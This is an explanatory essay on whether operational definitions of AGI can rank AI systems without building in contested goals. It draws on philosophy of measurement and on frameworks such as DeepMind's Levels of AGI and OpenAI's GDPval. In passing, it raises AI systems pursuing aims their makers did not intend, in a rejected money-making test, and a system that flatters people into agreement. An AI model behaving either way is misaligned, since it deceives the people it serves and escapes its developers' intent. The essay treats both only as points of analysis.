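# Can standard operational definitions of AGI compare systems without building in contested goals?

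## Operational definitions of AGI and the claim that they are neutral

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is capable across a broad range of tasks, with human performance as the usual yardstick. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it again in 2001 for the title of a book and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. There is no agreed test for AGI. People have proposed operational definitions, which define a concept by the procedure that tests for it, so that they can say that one system is closer to AGI than another, or that a certain law should apply once AGI arrives.

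The early proposals each tested for a single feat. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists several. In the coffee test, inspired by a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Ben Goertzel, who edited the book that Legg named, suggested that a robot should enrol at a university, attend classes as humans do and earn a degree. Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed testing whether machines could do the jobs that people do for pay. A machine might pass one of these tests and fail the others.

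An operational definition becomes a standard when many parties adopt it so that they can compare results. Defenders of an AGI standard liken it to a ruler. Two people can agree on a table's length even if they want the table for different purposes, and defenders argue that people could likewise agree on how two AI systems compare without agreeing on what AI is for. Critics reply that choosing the tasks, their weights and the human baseline already favours some goals over others.

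### Fixing a concept by its test

The idea behind operational definitions comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist. His experiments produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could yet measure it. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, length measured by ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are strictly two concepts, which may share a name because their results agree wherever both methods work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard the doctrine as extreme and outmoded. A relevant objection is that if the procedure is the whole meaning of the concept, the procedure is valid by definition, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it measures the right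 thing. Later psychologists kept operational definitions but treated them as provisional tools that state only part of what a concept means.

Engineers live comfortably with a quantity of this kind. Stanley Rockwell invented his hardness test in 1919, while working in a ball-bearing plant. Low (2001), in *Rockwell Hardness Measurement of Metallic Materials*, describes the procedure. A machine presses an indenter into the metal with a light force and records the depth. It adds a heavier force, holds it for a set time, removes it, and records the depth again under the light force alone. If *h* is the difference between the two depths in millimetres, the regular scales that use a diamond indenter give

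hardness = 100 − *h* / 0.002

while the regular scales that use a ball start from 130 instead of 100. A difference of 0.08 mm is therefore 60 on a diamond scale and 90 on a ball scale. The American standard defines thirty scales, each with its own combination of indenter and forces, and a number without its scale means nothing.

Low, Gettings and colleagues (1999) state in *Rockwell Hardness* that Rockwell hardness is not a fundamental physical property and that there is no independent way to measure it. A shared testing convention makes the readings comparable, and they are useful because they correlate with properties engineers care about, such as tensile strength and wear resistance. *Standard Test Methods for Rockwell Hardness of Metallic Materials* cautions, however, that a reading at one spot may not represent the whole part.

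### From an idea to a number

Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap* that AI benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring rule), unlike rulers, measure abstract attributes indirectly. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow from political science a four-step description of measuring a construct: background concept, systematised concept, measurement instrument and measurements.

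The background concept of mathematical reasoning, for example, is everything people mean by the phrase, from school arithmetic to a sense of which conjecture is worth a year's work. Different users care about different parts of it. Branford and Kraft contrast a software engineer, who cares whether a model gets the sums right in a particular application, with a cognitive scientist, who wants to know how closely its mathematical abilities resemble human ones.

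The systematised concept is an explicit definition of what to observe and why. Benchmarks already differ at this stage. Wallach and colleagues note that MATH starts from "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath starts from AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. These starting points address different questions, and someone had to choose which question to address, though neither choice is a mistake about mathematics.

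The instrument turns the definition into problems and scoring rules. For FrontierMath, the research institute Epoch AI worked with more than 70 mathematicians to write hundreds of original problems, which it left unpublished to keep them out of models' training data. Relying on the results also requires trust. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, funded the benchmark and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions under a verbal agreement not to train on them, and that Epoch AI held back 50 problems for independent testing.

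*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), citing Epoch AI, reports that the best model in September 2025, GPT-5, averaged 24.83%. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI ran both models in the same test software at maximum effort. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on that tier.

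Anyone can accept that 88 is more than 75 on the same problems under the same conditions, whatever they think mathematics is for. The claim that "Fable 5 is better at mathematical reasoning than GPT-5.5" is more contestable because it works back through the four steps, from the measurement to the background concept. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* questions how far difficult problem sets test reasoning. The evidence is better if "mathematical reasoning" is read more narrowly as contribution to research, since OpenAI reports that Astra has already helped to solve long-standing open problems. That evidence comes from outside the benchmark, much as tensile strength is measured outside the Rockwell test.

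Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The choice of meaning is then hidden in the code and the question set, where people without technical training can hardly contest it.

### A common language for comparing systems

Researchers rarely state outright that an AGI standard can be neutral, but they imply it in modest statements of purpose. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) reported the results of a 2009 workshop where researchers tried to draw a roadmap to AGI. Apart from technical and theoretical problems, they thought the greatest obstacle was the lack of "a common framework for collaboration and comparison of results". They offered a list of requirements as a "convenient point of departure" and expected others to revise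 it.

The list did include substantive commitments. One requirement, that the system "realize a symbol system", concerns how a machine works internally rather than what it can do. The group's "pragmatic goal", taken from Nilsson, is machines that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do for pay. A framework for comparing results would not have needed this requirement or this goal.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known recent attempt. It aims to provide "a common language to compare models, assess risks, and measure progress", modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. It places systems in a grid, with generality in the columns and performance in the rows. Narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide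 range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance runs from "No AI" at Level 0 through Emerging, Competent, Expert and Exceptional to Superhuman at Level 5. From Competent upwards, the levels refer to percentiles of human performance.

Morris and colleagues assign a general system a level only if it performs at that level on most tasks. In September 2023, they therefore classed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", although they judged it Competent at short essays and simple coding. They classed AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as Superhuman in the narrow category because it does its one task better than the world's top scientists.

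In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Morris called the scheme a "very practical, empirical definition". It is a practical vocabulary, but it is unfinished as an operational definition because it doesn't specify the tests. Morris and colleagues deliberately propose no benchmark because they consider the work very complex and think it needs a wide range of perspectives. They leave open which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must master, and whether some are compulsory. In terms of the four steps, the grid partly systematises the concept but provides no instrument for measuring it.

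Reviewers have criticized the same gaps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) cites Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object that a choice between "narrow" and "general" is too coarse and propose five degrees of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that there is no settled procedure for revising the levels, and that the choice of benchmarks remains linked to the laboratory that wrote the framework. A company that builds AI systems would therefore help decide how such systems are measured.

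In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, again including Morris and Legg, supplied some of what was missing. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose testing a system on unpublished tasks for each faculty, giving the same tasks to a sample of people, and reporting a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses. Their stated aim is again modest, a "practical framework" that is agnostic about how a system works inside. They leave the scoring formula open and say that good tests are scarce for several faculties, including learning and attention.

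### The deflationary reading

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) give the clearest statement of this modest stance, which they call deflationary, though they doubt that anyone keeps to it. On this reading, people adopt an AGI standard to compare systems consistently within it, and need not suppose that it is the only real or objective one. They make no claim about what intelligence is or what AI should aim at.

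They draw a parallel with human testing. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, to account for the pattern. Many researchers have treated *g* as a hidden cause inside the person. Critics answer that factor analysis, the statistical method behind *g*, cannot rule out other causal structures that would produce the same correlations. Deflationists about *g* can accept this criticism, because they use *g* only as shorthand for the fact that the scores are correlated, not as an explanation of it.

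This position is coherent, but it has the weakness that Bridgman's critics identified. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is "what the tests test". If AGI is likewise whatever the AGI tests test, the tests cannot measure the wrong thing, but we can infer little from a pass. That may be enough for comparing models, but it is not enough for assessing risks, which is also one of Morris and colleagues' aims. They expect "Expert AGI", for example, to bring job displacement, and a pure convention cannot support such a forecast. They would need correlations between AGI levels and consequences, like the one engineers have between hardness and tensile strength.

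Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that the best standard for measuring progress may not be the best for assessing risks, since the latter depends on which risks matter most. People who fear human extinction would want different tests from people who worry about present harms. The deflationary reading is therefore strongest where a standard is used only to compare systems, and it weakens as the standard is used for more purposes.

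### Three ways to embed a goal

Whether a standard "embeds a goal" is hard to settle while the phrase covers three different claims. The Rockwell test helps to separate them.

Values may have guided the people who chose the standard. Rockwell wanted a fast check on bearing parts, and industry probably took up his test because it is cheap, quick and leaves only a small dent. Morris and colleagues do not require physical tasks for AGI and mention that machines lag behind in physical abilities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see this choice as a preference for the mental over the physical. This point should not be given too much weight, because probably every standard embeds goals in this sense, and people can use a standard without sharing those goals, just as someone with no interest in ball bearings can read a hardness number.

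A different claim is that a definition's wording presupposes that something is good. Nothing in the Rockwell procedure implies that hard metal is better than soft, but AGI definitions often refer to what people value. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and Morris and colleagues ask for benchmark tasks that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons. Someone applying these definitions could perhaps identify those values from wage statistics or surveys without sharing them. The word "intelligence" raises the same difficulty if, as many philosophers hold, it is a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates.

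Finally, using a standard may promote a goal even if the standard's wording is neutral. A buyer who writes a minimum hardness into a contract gives the steelmaker a reason to harden the steel. Similarly, Branford and Kraft argue that AI developers build the kind of system that scores well on benchmarks because high scores bring citations, downloads and public trust. This is a causal claim, so settling it requires evidence about what laboratories do, not just a close reading of the definition.

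A standard may be neutral in one respect but not in another. One developed for openly commercial reasons could still have neutral wording and hardly any influence, while one drafted carefully by a disinterested committee could redirect much of the field's research money.

Whatever its authors intend, any AGI standard has to settle six things:

- the unit of achievement, meaning what counts as success: tasks passed, jobs done, or speed of learning;
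- the tasks, and whether making coffee in a stranger's kitchen belongs among them or only work at a screen;
- the weights, which decide how much a gain in mathematics counts against a loss in social cognition;
- the yardstick, usually a group of humans, which may be the general public, skilled adults or the best in the world;
- the test conditions, including the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions;
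- the threshold at which a system qualifies, which Morris and colleagues expect to be "a very high percentage" of the tasks but decline to fix.

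## Whether using a definition commits its user to the goals behind it

The people who write an AGI standard have reasons for settling those six matters as they do. A researcher who uses the test to report that system A scores higher than system B may not know those reasons or may reject them. Philosophers of social science have long argued over whether such a report would still commit her to them, though their examples were cruelty, well-being and human intelligence rather than AGI.

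### Meeting a standard and approving of it

In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961), Ernest Nagel distinguished two kinds of value judgement. A characterising judgement estimates how far a thing shows some recognised feature, while an appraising judgement approves or disapproves of it. He argued that critics confused the two when they held that facts and values are too fused in the study of human behaviour for social science to be neutral.

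His example is anaemia. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal and so is less able to keep its temperature constant. A physiologist who concludes that an animal is anaemic has characterised it by comparing it with a standard. This takes some judgement, since the normal count is vague and varies with age and altitude. If she adds that anaemia is undesirable and deplores the animal's condition, she has also appraised it. She can't consistently deplore the animal's anaemia without accepting that it is anaemic, but someone else could accept the same finding and welcome it, as a pest controller would if his poison worked by making rats bleed.

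Carl Hempel, in *Science and Human Values* (1960), made a related distinction about advice. Suppose research had established that a restrictive upbringing leaves children anxious and stunts their initiative, while a permissive one makes them happier and more resourceful. Hempel argued that this would show only that if children are to become happy, secure and creative, then it is better to raise them permissively, not that permissive upbringing is better whatever the goal. In general, "action M is good for reaching goal G" means that M will certainly or probably bring G about, or that G will certainly or probably not come about without M. Both claims can be tested with evidence, and neither contains a moral term.

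Whether to pursue G at all is a categorical judgement, which Hempel thought no evidence could settle. He borrowed the sociologist Max Weber's comparison of science to a map, which can show us how to reach a place but not where to go. Even if an adviser could foresee every consequence of every option, we would still have to decide which consequences were best.

Together, the two distinctions give an argument that an AGI standard can be neutral:

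1. "System A scores higher than system B on standard S" is a claim about how far each system meets S.
2. A claim about how far something meets a standard does not entail that the standard is worth meeting.
3. So a person can assert the comparison while rejecting the goals of the people who wrote S.
4. Any advice based on the comparison can take the form "if the goal is G, then A does better than B".
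5. So a person can also give such advice without endorsing G.

Premise 1 holds only for a fully specified test. If S fixes the questions, the marking scheme and the weights, anyone can work out the scores without forming an opinion on what is worthwhile. Several AGI definitions are not fully specified. Nilsson's employment test, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote it, counts the share of human jobs that machines can "acceptably" perform, and somebody must decide what is acceptable from a nurse or a translator. The Levels of AGI grid leaves the tasks open, so anyone who places a system in it has to choose them first. Users of these definitions therefore have to make some of the choices whose neutrality is in dispute.

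Premise 2 looks secure. An investor and a campaigner for a ban on AGI can both accept that system A is closer to AGI than system B on some agreed test, even though the investor counts this in A's favour and the campaigner counts it against A. The campaigner doesn't contradict herself by accepting the comparison, so the comparison itself doesn't imply approval.

Premise 4 is true but less useful than it seems. If G is a high score on S, the conditional is trivial. If G is something outside the test, such as keeping a hospital's records accurately, the conditional is useful, but it is a prediction that the scores alone do not establish. In his example, Hempel assumed that someone had already done the research on children. Stating a claim as a conditional makes its goal explicit, but someone still has to find the evidence.

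Some critics object that people value means as well as ends, so even a claim about means involves a value judgment. Nagel imagined a man who needs a car and can borrow the money either from a bank or from friends who would charge no interest. He chooses the bank because he dislikes owing favours to friends, but that dislike doesn't affect whether either loan would get him the car. Similarly, a hospital might refuse to buy system A because it objects to how the developer obtained its training data, and still accept that A keeps better records than B.

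The argument therefore holds for a finished test if people report its results simply as performance on that test, but critics of AGI standards reply that hardly anyone does.

### Intelligence as a thick concept

A headline is more likely to announce that A is more intelligent than B than that A scores higher on S. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, citing Elizabeth Anderson (2002), in *Situated Knowledge and the Interplay of Value Judgments and Evidence*, among others, class intelligence with health and well-being as a thick concept. They conclude that people who define or measure intelligence inevitably build ethical values into its boundaries and into the method of measurement. Extended to the users of a standard, the argument would run as follows:

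1. "Intelligence" both describes and evaluates.
2. To define or measure such a concept, people have to judge which behaviour is desirable.
3. An AGI standard defines or measures a kind of intelligence.
4. So the people who write an AGI standard have to judge which behaviour is desirable.
5. So the people who use the standard are committed to that judgement.

Nagel already accepted Premise 1, as did Leo Strauss, the political philosopher he was answering. Strauss had asked how anyone could discuss opinion polls without noticing that many answers come from "unintelligent, uninformed, deceitful, and irrational people". Nagel agreed that such words usually carry disapproval. He replied that physicists also express disapproval when they call a clock inaccurate or a pump inefficient, and nobody concludes that physics is impossible. He thought the description could be distinguished from the disapproval,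 even when separating them would be tedious.

Strauss thought some cases could not be treated this way. He thought a strictly factual account of a concentration camp that left out the word "cruel" would be a bitter satire. But he also said that any reader who was not completely stupid would see from that account that the acts were cruel. If so, the account already contains the facts on which readers base that judgement. Strauss may be right that leaving out the word would be grotesque, but this is a point about how people ought to write, and it doesn't show that the facts can't be separated from the judgement.

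New cases are harder for Nagel. Surgery and torture both hurt people, and someone who doesn't know why people object to cruelty might not know which other painful acts to group with torture. AGI standards have the same difficulty with borderline cases. If a system is very good at flattering people into agreement, it is hard to decide whether that is social intelligence or a defect without a view about which social abilities are worth having. Users of a finished test don't have to answer this question because the list of tasks is fixed, but anyone who revises the list does.

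Premise 2 is too strong. A psychologist might include a vocabulary test because it predicts scores on many other tests, without thinking a large vocabulary especially desirable. When a good theory determines which abilities to include, the definers' values affect the choice less. AGI has no agreed theory of this kind, and disputes about it are often over which abilities are important. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite two prominent researchers who wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while admitting that the models were weak at arithmetic and factual accuracy. Other researchers regarded arithmetic and logical reasoning as necessary parts. More testing of the same models could hardly have ended that disagreement.

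Step 5 does not follow from step 4, even if we grant premises 1 to 3. An atheist who has studied a church's doctrine can sort its heretical books from its orthodox ones without condemning any of them, even though "heretical" is a word of condemnation. Hempel contrasted "killing is evil", which sets a standard for conduct, with the statement that many religions condemn killing as evil, which is a fact about religions. A researcher can likewise use "more generally intelligent" to mean "more generally intelligent according to S".

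This way of speaking works only if the audience recognises it. The atheist's readers know she is applying someone else's rules. But when a company announces that its model is the most intelligent in the world, it wants customers to hear praise, and the claim is still praise even if a footnote cites S. The speaker takes on the commitment by using the word without qualification, so someone else can cite the same score without taking it on.

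### Mixed claims

Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), makes a version of the criticism that covers scientific findings as well as single words. She defines a "mixed claim" as an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, political, aesthetic or prudential judgement (one about what is good for a person). A preference for simple or explanatory theories does not make a claim mixed.

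One of Alexandrova's examples is the finding that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being in three main ways: as the balance of positive over negative emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as flourishing, which includes competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning. Choosing among them partly means taking a view of what makes a life go well, and the choice can reverse a result. She cites a 2010 finding by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether economic growth promotes well-being would then depend on which of the two a government measured.

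"More computing power makes AI systems more generally intelligent" is also a mixed claim if a judgement about which abilities are worth having helped define "generally intelligent". "A scores higher than B on S" is not a mixed claim, because it compares two scores without asserting a causal or statistical relation. S itself may still be a mixed measure, which Alexandrova also allows for.

A mixed measure limits what its users can find. In Alexandrova's example, researchers who equate well-being with pleasant feeling can never find that a tormented artist's life is going well, however strongly the artist endorses it. Similarly, a standard that tests only work done at a screen can't credit a robot for carpentry. Such a limit does not by itself rig the comparison. Anderson argues in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004) that values guide research illegitimately when they drive it to a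 predetermined conclusion. A screen-only standard usually leaves open whether A or B will win. It would fail her criterion if its designers had looked at the results first and then chosen the tasks on which A was ahead.

Nagel's followers respond to mixed claims by rewriting them as conditionals. "Happiness can impede well-being" becomes "if well-being is good functioning across many domains of life, then happiness can impede it". Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgement, since somebody must still choose what goes after the "if". Scientists could adopt the public's conception of well-being, but members of the public disagree about what it is. They could study every conception, but there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers and elected bodies, which in her view would waste what scientists have learnt about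 values from their own work. Developmental psychologists, for instance, regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they know how institutions harm orphans.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, disputes each point. He argues that scientists could record how many people hold each conception, or pick one simply because nobody has studied it yet. Philosophers or legislators who did their job properly, he adds, would consult the scientists. He also argues that once researchers state a definition openly, their results are relative to it. The results then hold or fail whether or not the researchers endorse the values that shaped the definition.

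Peters has the stronger argument about what commits a user, because putting a conception of well-being after an "if" doesn't amount to endorsing it. But Alexandrova is right that the conditional doesn't remove values from the research as a whole. Someone decided which conditionals were worth testing, and a reader who sees only one may assume there are no others.

Alexandrova also holds that a scientist who follows an established procedure is implicitly committed to the value judgement behind it. This seems right if the scientist publishes the result as a finding about "well-being", but wrong if she calls it a finding about reported life satisfaction. In practice people forget the difference. For example, a British Treasury economist told a civil servant Alexandrova knows that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means". Alexandrova calls this danger inattention and pairs it with imposition,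 where scientists apply a conception of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject.

As a remedy, she proposes that researchers state the value judgements in their measures, then check whether a finding holds under other reasonable conceptions. If it does, the disagreement need not hold them up. If it does not, they should put the choice of conception to a deliberation that includes experts, policymakers and a sample of the people whom the results will affect. Her model is an inquiry run by Britain's statistics office between 2010 and 2012, which published proposed measures of national well-being and asked the public what was missing. The final index combined happiness and life satisfaction with objective indicators such as life expectancy.

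People who write an AGI standard could likewise publish their reasons for each choice, test whether A still outranks B under other choices, and consult the workers, patients or pupils whom the results would affect. Consultation would matter most where the first two steps left a real conflict. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who also favour participation, doubt that disclosure alone is enough. They cite an argument, from a study of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that lay readers often lack the expertise to turn a disclosed assumption into an alternative they would prefer. Participation can also be lopsided. Developed nations supplied 89% of the government reviews of the panel's summary for policymakers. A standard would still contain values after a well-run consultation, but the people who took part would have a reason to accept them.

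### Stipulating a new meaning

A defender of neutrality might prefer to remove the evaluation from the word itself through explication, Rudolf Carnap's method of deliberately replacing an unclear everyday concept with a more precise one made for a purpose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists the four qualities that Carnap's tradition requires of the replacement: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Zoologists did something like this when they stopped counting whales as fish, which nobody takes as a criticism of whales. They gave up some similarity to ordinary usage for a category about which they could say more.

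In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) stipulate a definition of AGI. They accept that intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, and do not claim that their definition captures what the word has always meant. Five of its conditions concern how a system is organised. For example, one asks whether the system can revise a single knowledge structure without retraining, and they argue that the answer does not depend on whether anyone approves of the result. They do not claim the same neutrality for the name "true intelligence", which implies that other systems are not truly intelligent, and they warn readers to treat it as "a flag planted in contested territory". They considered more neutral names but kept this one because the contrast with mimicry is the point of their paper.

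The definition may therefore be neutral in everything except its title. That helps anyone who checks a system against the conditions, but full neutrality would require a neutral title too. If the result were called an "S-score", nobody would mistake it for praise, but few people outside the field would take any interest in it. Calling it general intelligence keeps the public's attention, but readers then bring along their usual approval of intelligence and their usual expectations of what an intelligent being can do. Carnap's requirement of similarity makes the second option hard to avoid, because a replacement with no resemblance to the old concept changes the subject.

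A concept can be fruitful for some uses and not for others. The zoologists' category suits the study of anatomy and descent, but a ministry that licenses boats might reasonably want one that covers everything people catch at sea, including whales. Neither category is mistaken, and each is neutral for someone who shares its purpose. Stipulating a meaning for AGI would likewise replace an approval hidden in the word with an openly stated purpose, which people would then have to agree on.

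### One standard, several purposes

The most serious argument against neutrality needs no premise about the word "intelligence". It develops the point made by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that measuring progress and assessing risks may call for different standards. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. People want an AGI standard for several purposes.
2. The standard that serves one purpose best may serve another badly.
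3. Where purposes conflict, whoever chooses a single standard gives one of them priority.
4. Which purpose deserves priority is a question of value.
5. So the choice of a single standard takes a side on a question of value.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives reasons to accept premise 2. A body that has to rule on whether a system qualifies as AGI cannot tolerate the vagueness that is acceptable to people who only want a shared vocabulary. Forecasters need a measure tied to trends they can follow. Someone who wants a trigger for safety precautions should prefer one that goes off early and accept some false alarms, but those false alarms would be a fault in a standard used for rulings.

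Nagel illustrates how values enter in the case of the trigger. A manufacturer feeds a new batch of medicine to a hundred guinea pigs, and three fall gravely ill. The cause might be chance or a toxic batch. No decision rule can exclude both the error of poisoning patients and the error of scrapping good medicine, so the manufacturer must first settle how much worse the first would be. The decision rule depends on that appraising judgement.

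The number of sick animals, however, is the same for everyone. If another batch had made nine guinea pigs ill, people who disagreed about where to draw the line would still agree that more animals had fallen ill after eating it. Likewise, two people may disagree over whether a score of 80 should count as AGI, because one of them fears a late warning more than a false one, and still agree that a system scoring 85 is ahead of one scoring 75. This part of the argument therefore applies to the verdict "this system is AGI" but not to the ranking of systems.

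The choice of tasks can also affect the ranking. Someone worried about biological weapons would test whether a system can guide an amateur through laboratory work, while someone worried about unfair hiring would test how it sorts job applications. System A might look more worrying on one test and system B on the other. No neutral fact about the two systems determines which test should be called a "risk assessment".

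In Morris and colleagues' framework, the goal of comparing systems conflicted with another goal. They rejected a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, partly because it might introduce alignment risks, meaning dangers from systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues infer that avoiding such risks was an unstated requirement of the framework. The requirement is sensible, but this objection was about safety, and a test that is dangerous to run might still compare systems well.

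Premises 3 and 4 are harder to reject for people who choose a standard than for people who go along with it. A small company may report its results on S because its customers ask for them. It accepts that others set the priorities, but it may think those priorities are wrong. Step 5 therefore describes committees, large laboratories and governments better than it describes ordinary users.

The argument also depends on there being a single standard. If each purpose had its own, nobody would have to rank the purposes, and each standard could be stated as one of Hempel's conditionals, such as "to find out which system could help an amateur make a pathogen, use this test" or "to find out which could run a warehouse, use that one." People with opposed aims could accept all of these statements, provided there was evidence that the tests predicted what they were supposed to predict.

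This answer works, but it sacrifices breadth, which is what distinguished an AGI standard from an ordinary benchmark. "Assessing risk" covers many different risks, and "measuring progress" leaves open what the progress is towards. Each time somebody splits a purpose in two, a disagreement disappears and the resulting standards become narrower. If the splitting went far enough, there would be one test for each goal, and none of them would test general intelligence. Once system A leads on some tests and system B on others, nobody can say which is closer to AGI without deciding how much each purpose matters.

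Separate standards would also leave open which systems count as AGI. A law or contract that takes effect when AGI arrives needs a yes-or-no answer, so its drafters would have to pick one of the standards. They could avoid the dispute by naming the particular ability that concerns them instead of "AGI".

### What the arguments establish about embedded goals

All sides can accept that people's values guide which standard they choose. Nagel thought this was as true of physiologists as of sociologists, and that it didn't prevent objective results in either field. For AGI, the strongest support for this claim is the argument from several purposes, because that argument would still apply if everyone stopped using the word "intelligence".

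Whether a standard's wording presupposes that something is good depends on how people state the result. The arguments from thick concepts and mixed claims are convincing when someone says, without qualification, that A is more generally intelligent than B. They do not apply when someone reports the scores, or says that A is more generally intelligent than B if one accepts the definition. Nagel, Hempel and Peters together explain why.

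None of these arguments settles whether using a standard promotes a goal. Nagel's distinction concerns what a speaker must accept, and a researcher may accept nothing beyond the scores while her published rankings lead funders to support an aim she dislikes. The geographers Debbie Hopkins and Tim Schwanen, whom Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, make a similar criticism of the self-driving levels that Morris and colleagues took as their model. They argue that the levels, which engineers presented as an aid to communication, promote a single vision of automation as the future of transport. If they are right, the levels promote this vision even though the engineers intended them to be neutral.

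## What each definition counts as general intelligence

Anyone writing an AGI standard must first choose its unit of achievement, meaning what counts as success. Two definitions that both use the term "human-level" can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system if one measures the tasks it completes and the other measures how efficiently it learns. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones therefore groups definitions by unit rather than wording. Most measure tasks completed, paid work done, human-like abilities or learning efficiency.

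### Tasks completed

The most familiar kind of definition counts a system as AGI if it matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI grid is a graded version of this. Testers pick tasks, give them to the system and compare its results with people's. Aguilera Briones thinks the best defence of this definition is the practical point that demanding further proof of generality starts to look like metaphysics when a machine already does expert work in many fields.

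The result is only as general as the task list, and whoever makes the claim often writes the list, so a company could leave out whatever its model does badly. One remedy is to let a judge choose what to test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine by text, on any subject, and tries to tell which is which. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the judge designs whole tasks that neither the AI nor a human subject sees in advance.

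Letting each judge choose the tasks makes the test hard to train for, but it also makes the results hard to compare. If one judge has system A plan a wedding and another has system B reconcile a company's accounts, nobody can say which did better. Giving both systems the same secret tasks would make their results comparable, but someone would again have to draw up the list of tasks.

Counting tasks also fails to separate how many things a system can do from how well it does them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats these as separate dimensions, giving the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, cares mainly about breadth, and in 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared that AGI had arrived. Their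 claim and DeepMind's "Emerging" rating for ChatGPT are compatible as descriptions of what the models could do, but they differ on how well a system must do many things to count as AGI.

A standard of this kind favours finished output of the types its designers chose to require. It doesn't take into account whether a system learnt from little data, and meeting it doesn't show whether the system will do equally well on the next unfamiliar task.

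### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI have really arrived?"), notes that this definition doesn't require consciousness, emotion or human-like thought, and that it closely fits the products OpenAI has been building. OpenAI may have tailored the definition to its products, but the charter came out four years before ChatGPT, so the company may equally have chosen the products to suit the definition.

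This unit is appealing because many people care about AGI mainly for its effect on jobs. Nils Nilsson had the same thought in 2005, when he proposed replacing Turing's test with his employment test. He hoped for general-purpose systems that could learn a job the way a new employee does. But the share of jobs that machines can do would also rise if engineers wrote a separate program for each job.

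Whether a definition counts tasks or whole occupations can make a surprising difference. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts gave even odds that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but gave even odds to the full automation of labour only by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The surveys are too old to be much use as forecasts, but the 69-year gap is still good evidence that experts react differently to two units that should be nearly equivalent.

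The charter does not include a test. OpenAI came closer to providing one in 2025 with GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it took the occupations with the highest total pay and kept those that consist mostly of knowledge work. This gave 44 occupations, including software developers, lawyers and nurses. Experienced professionals turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI chose this method because it expected adoption figures to lag years behind what AI can do, since businesses adopt new technology slowly.

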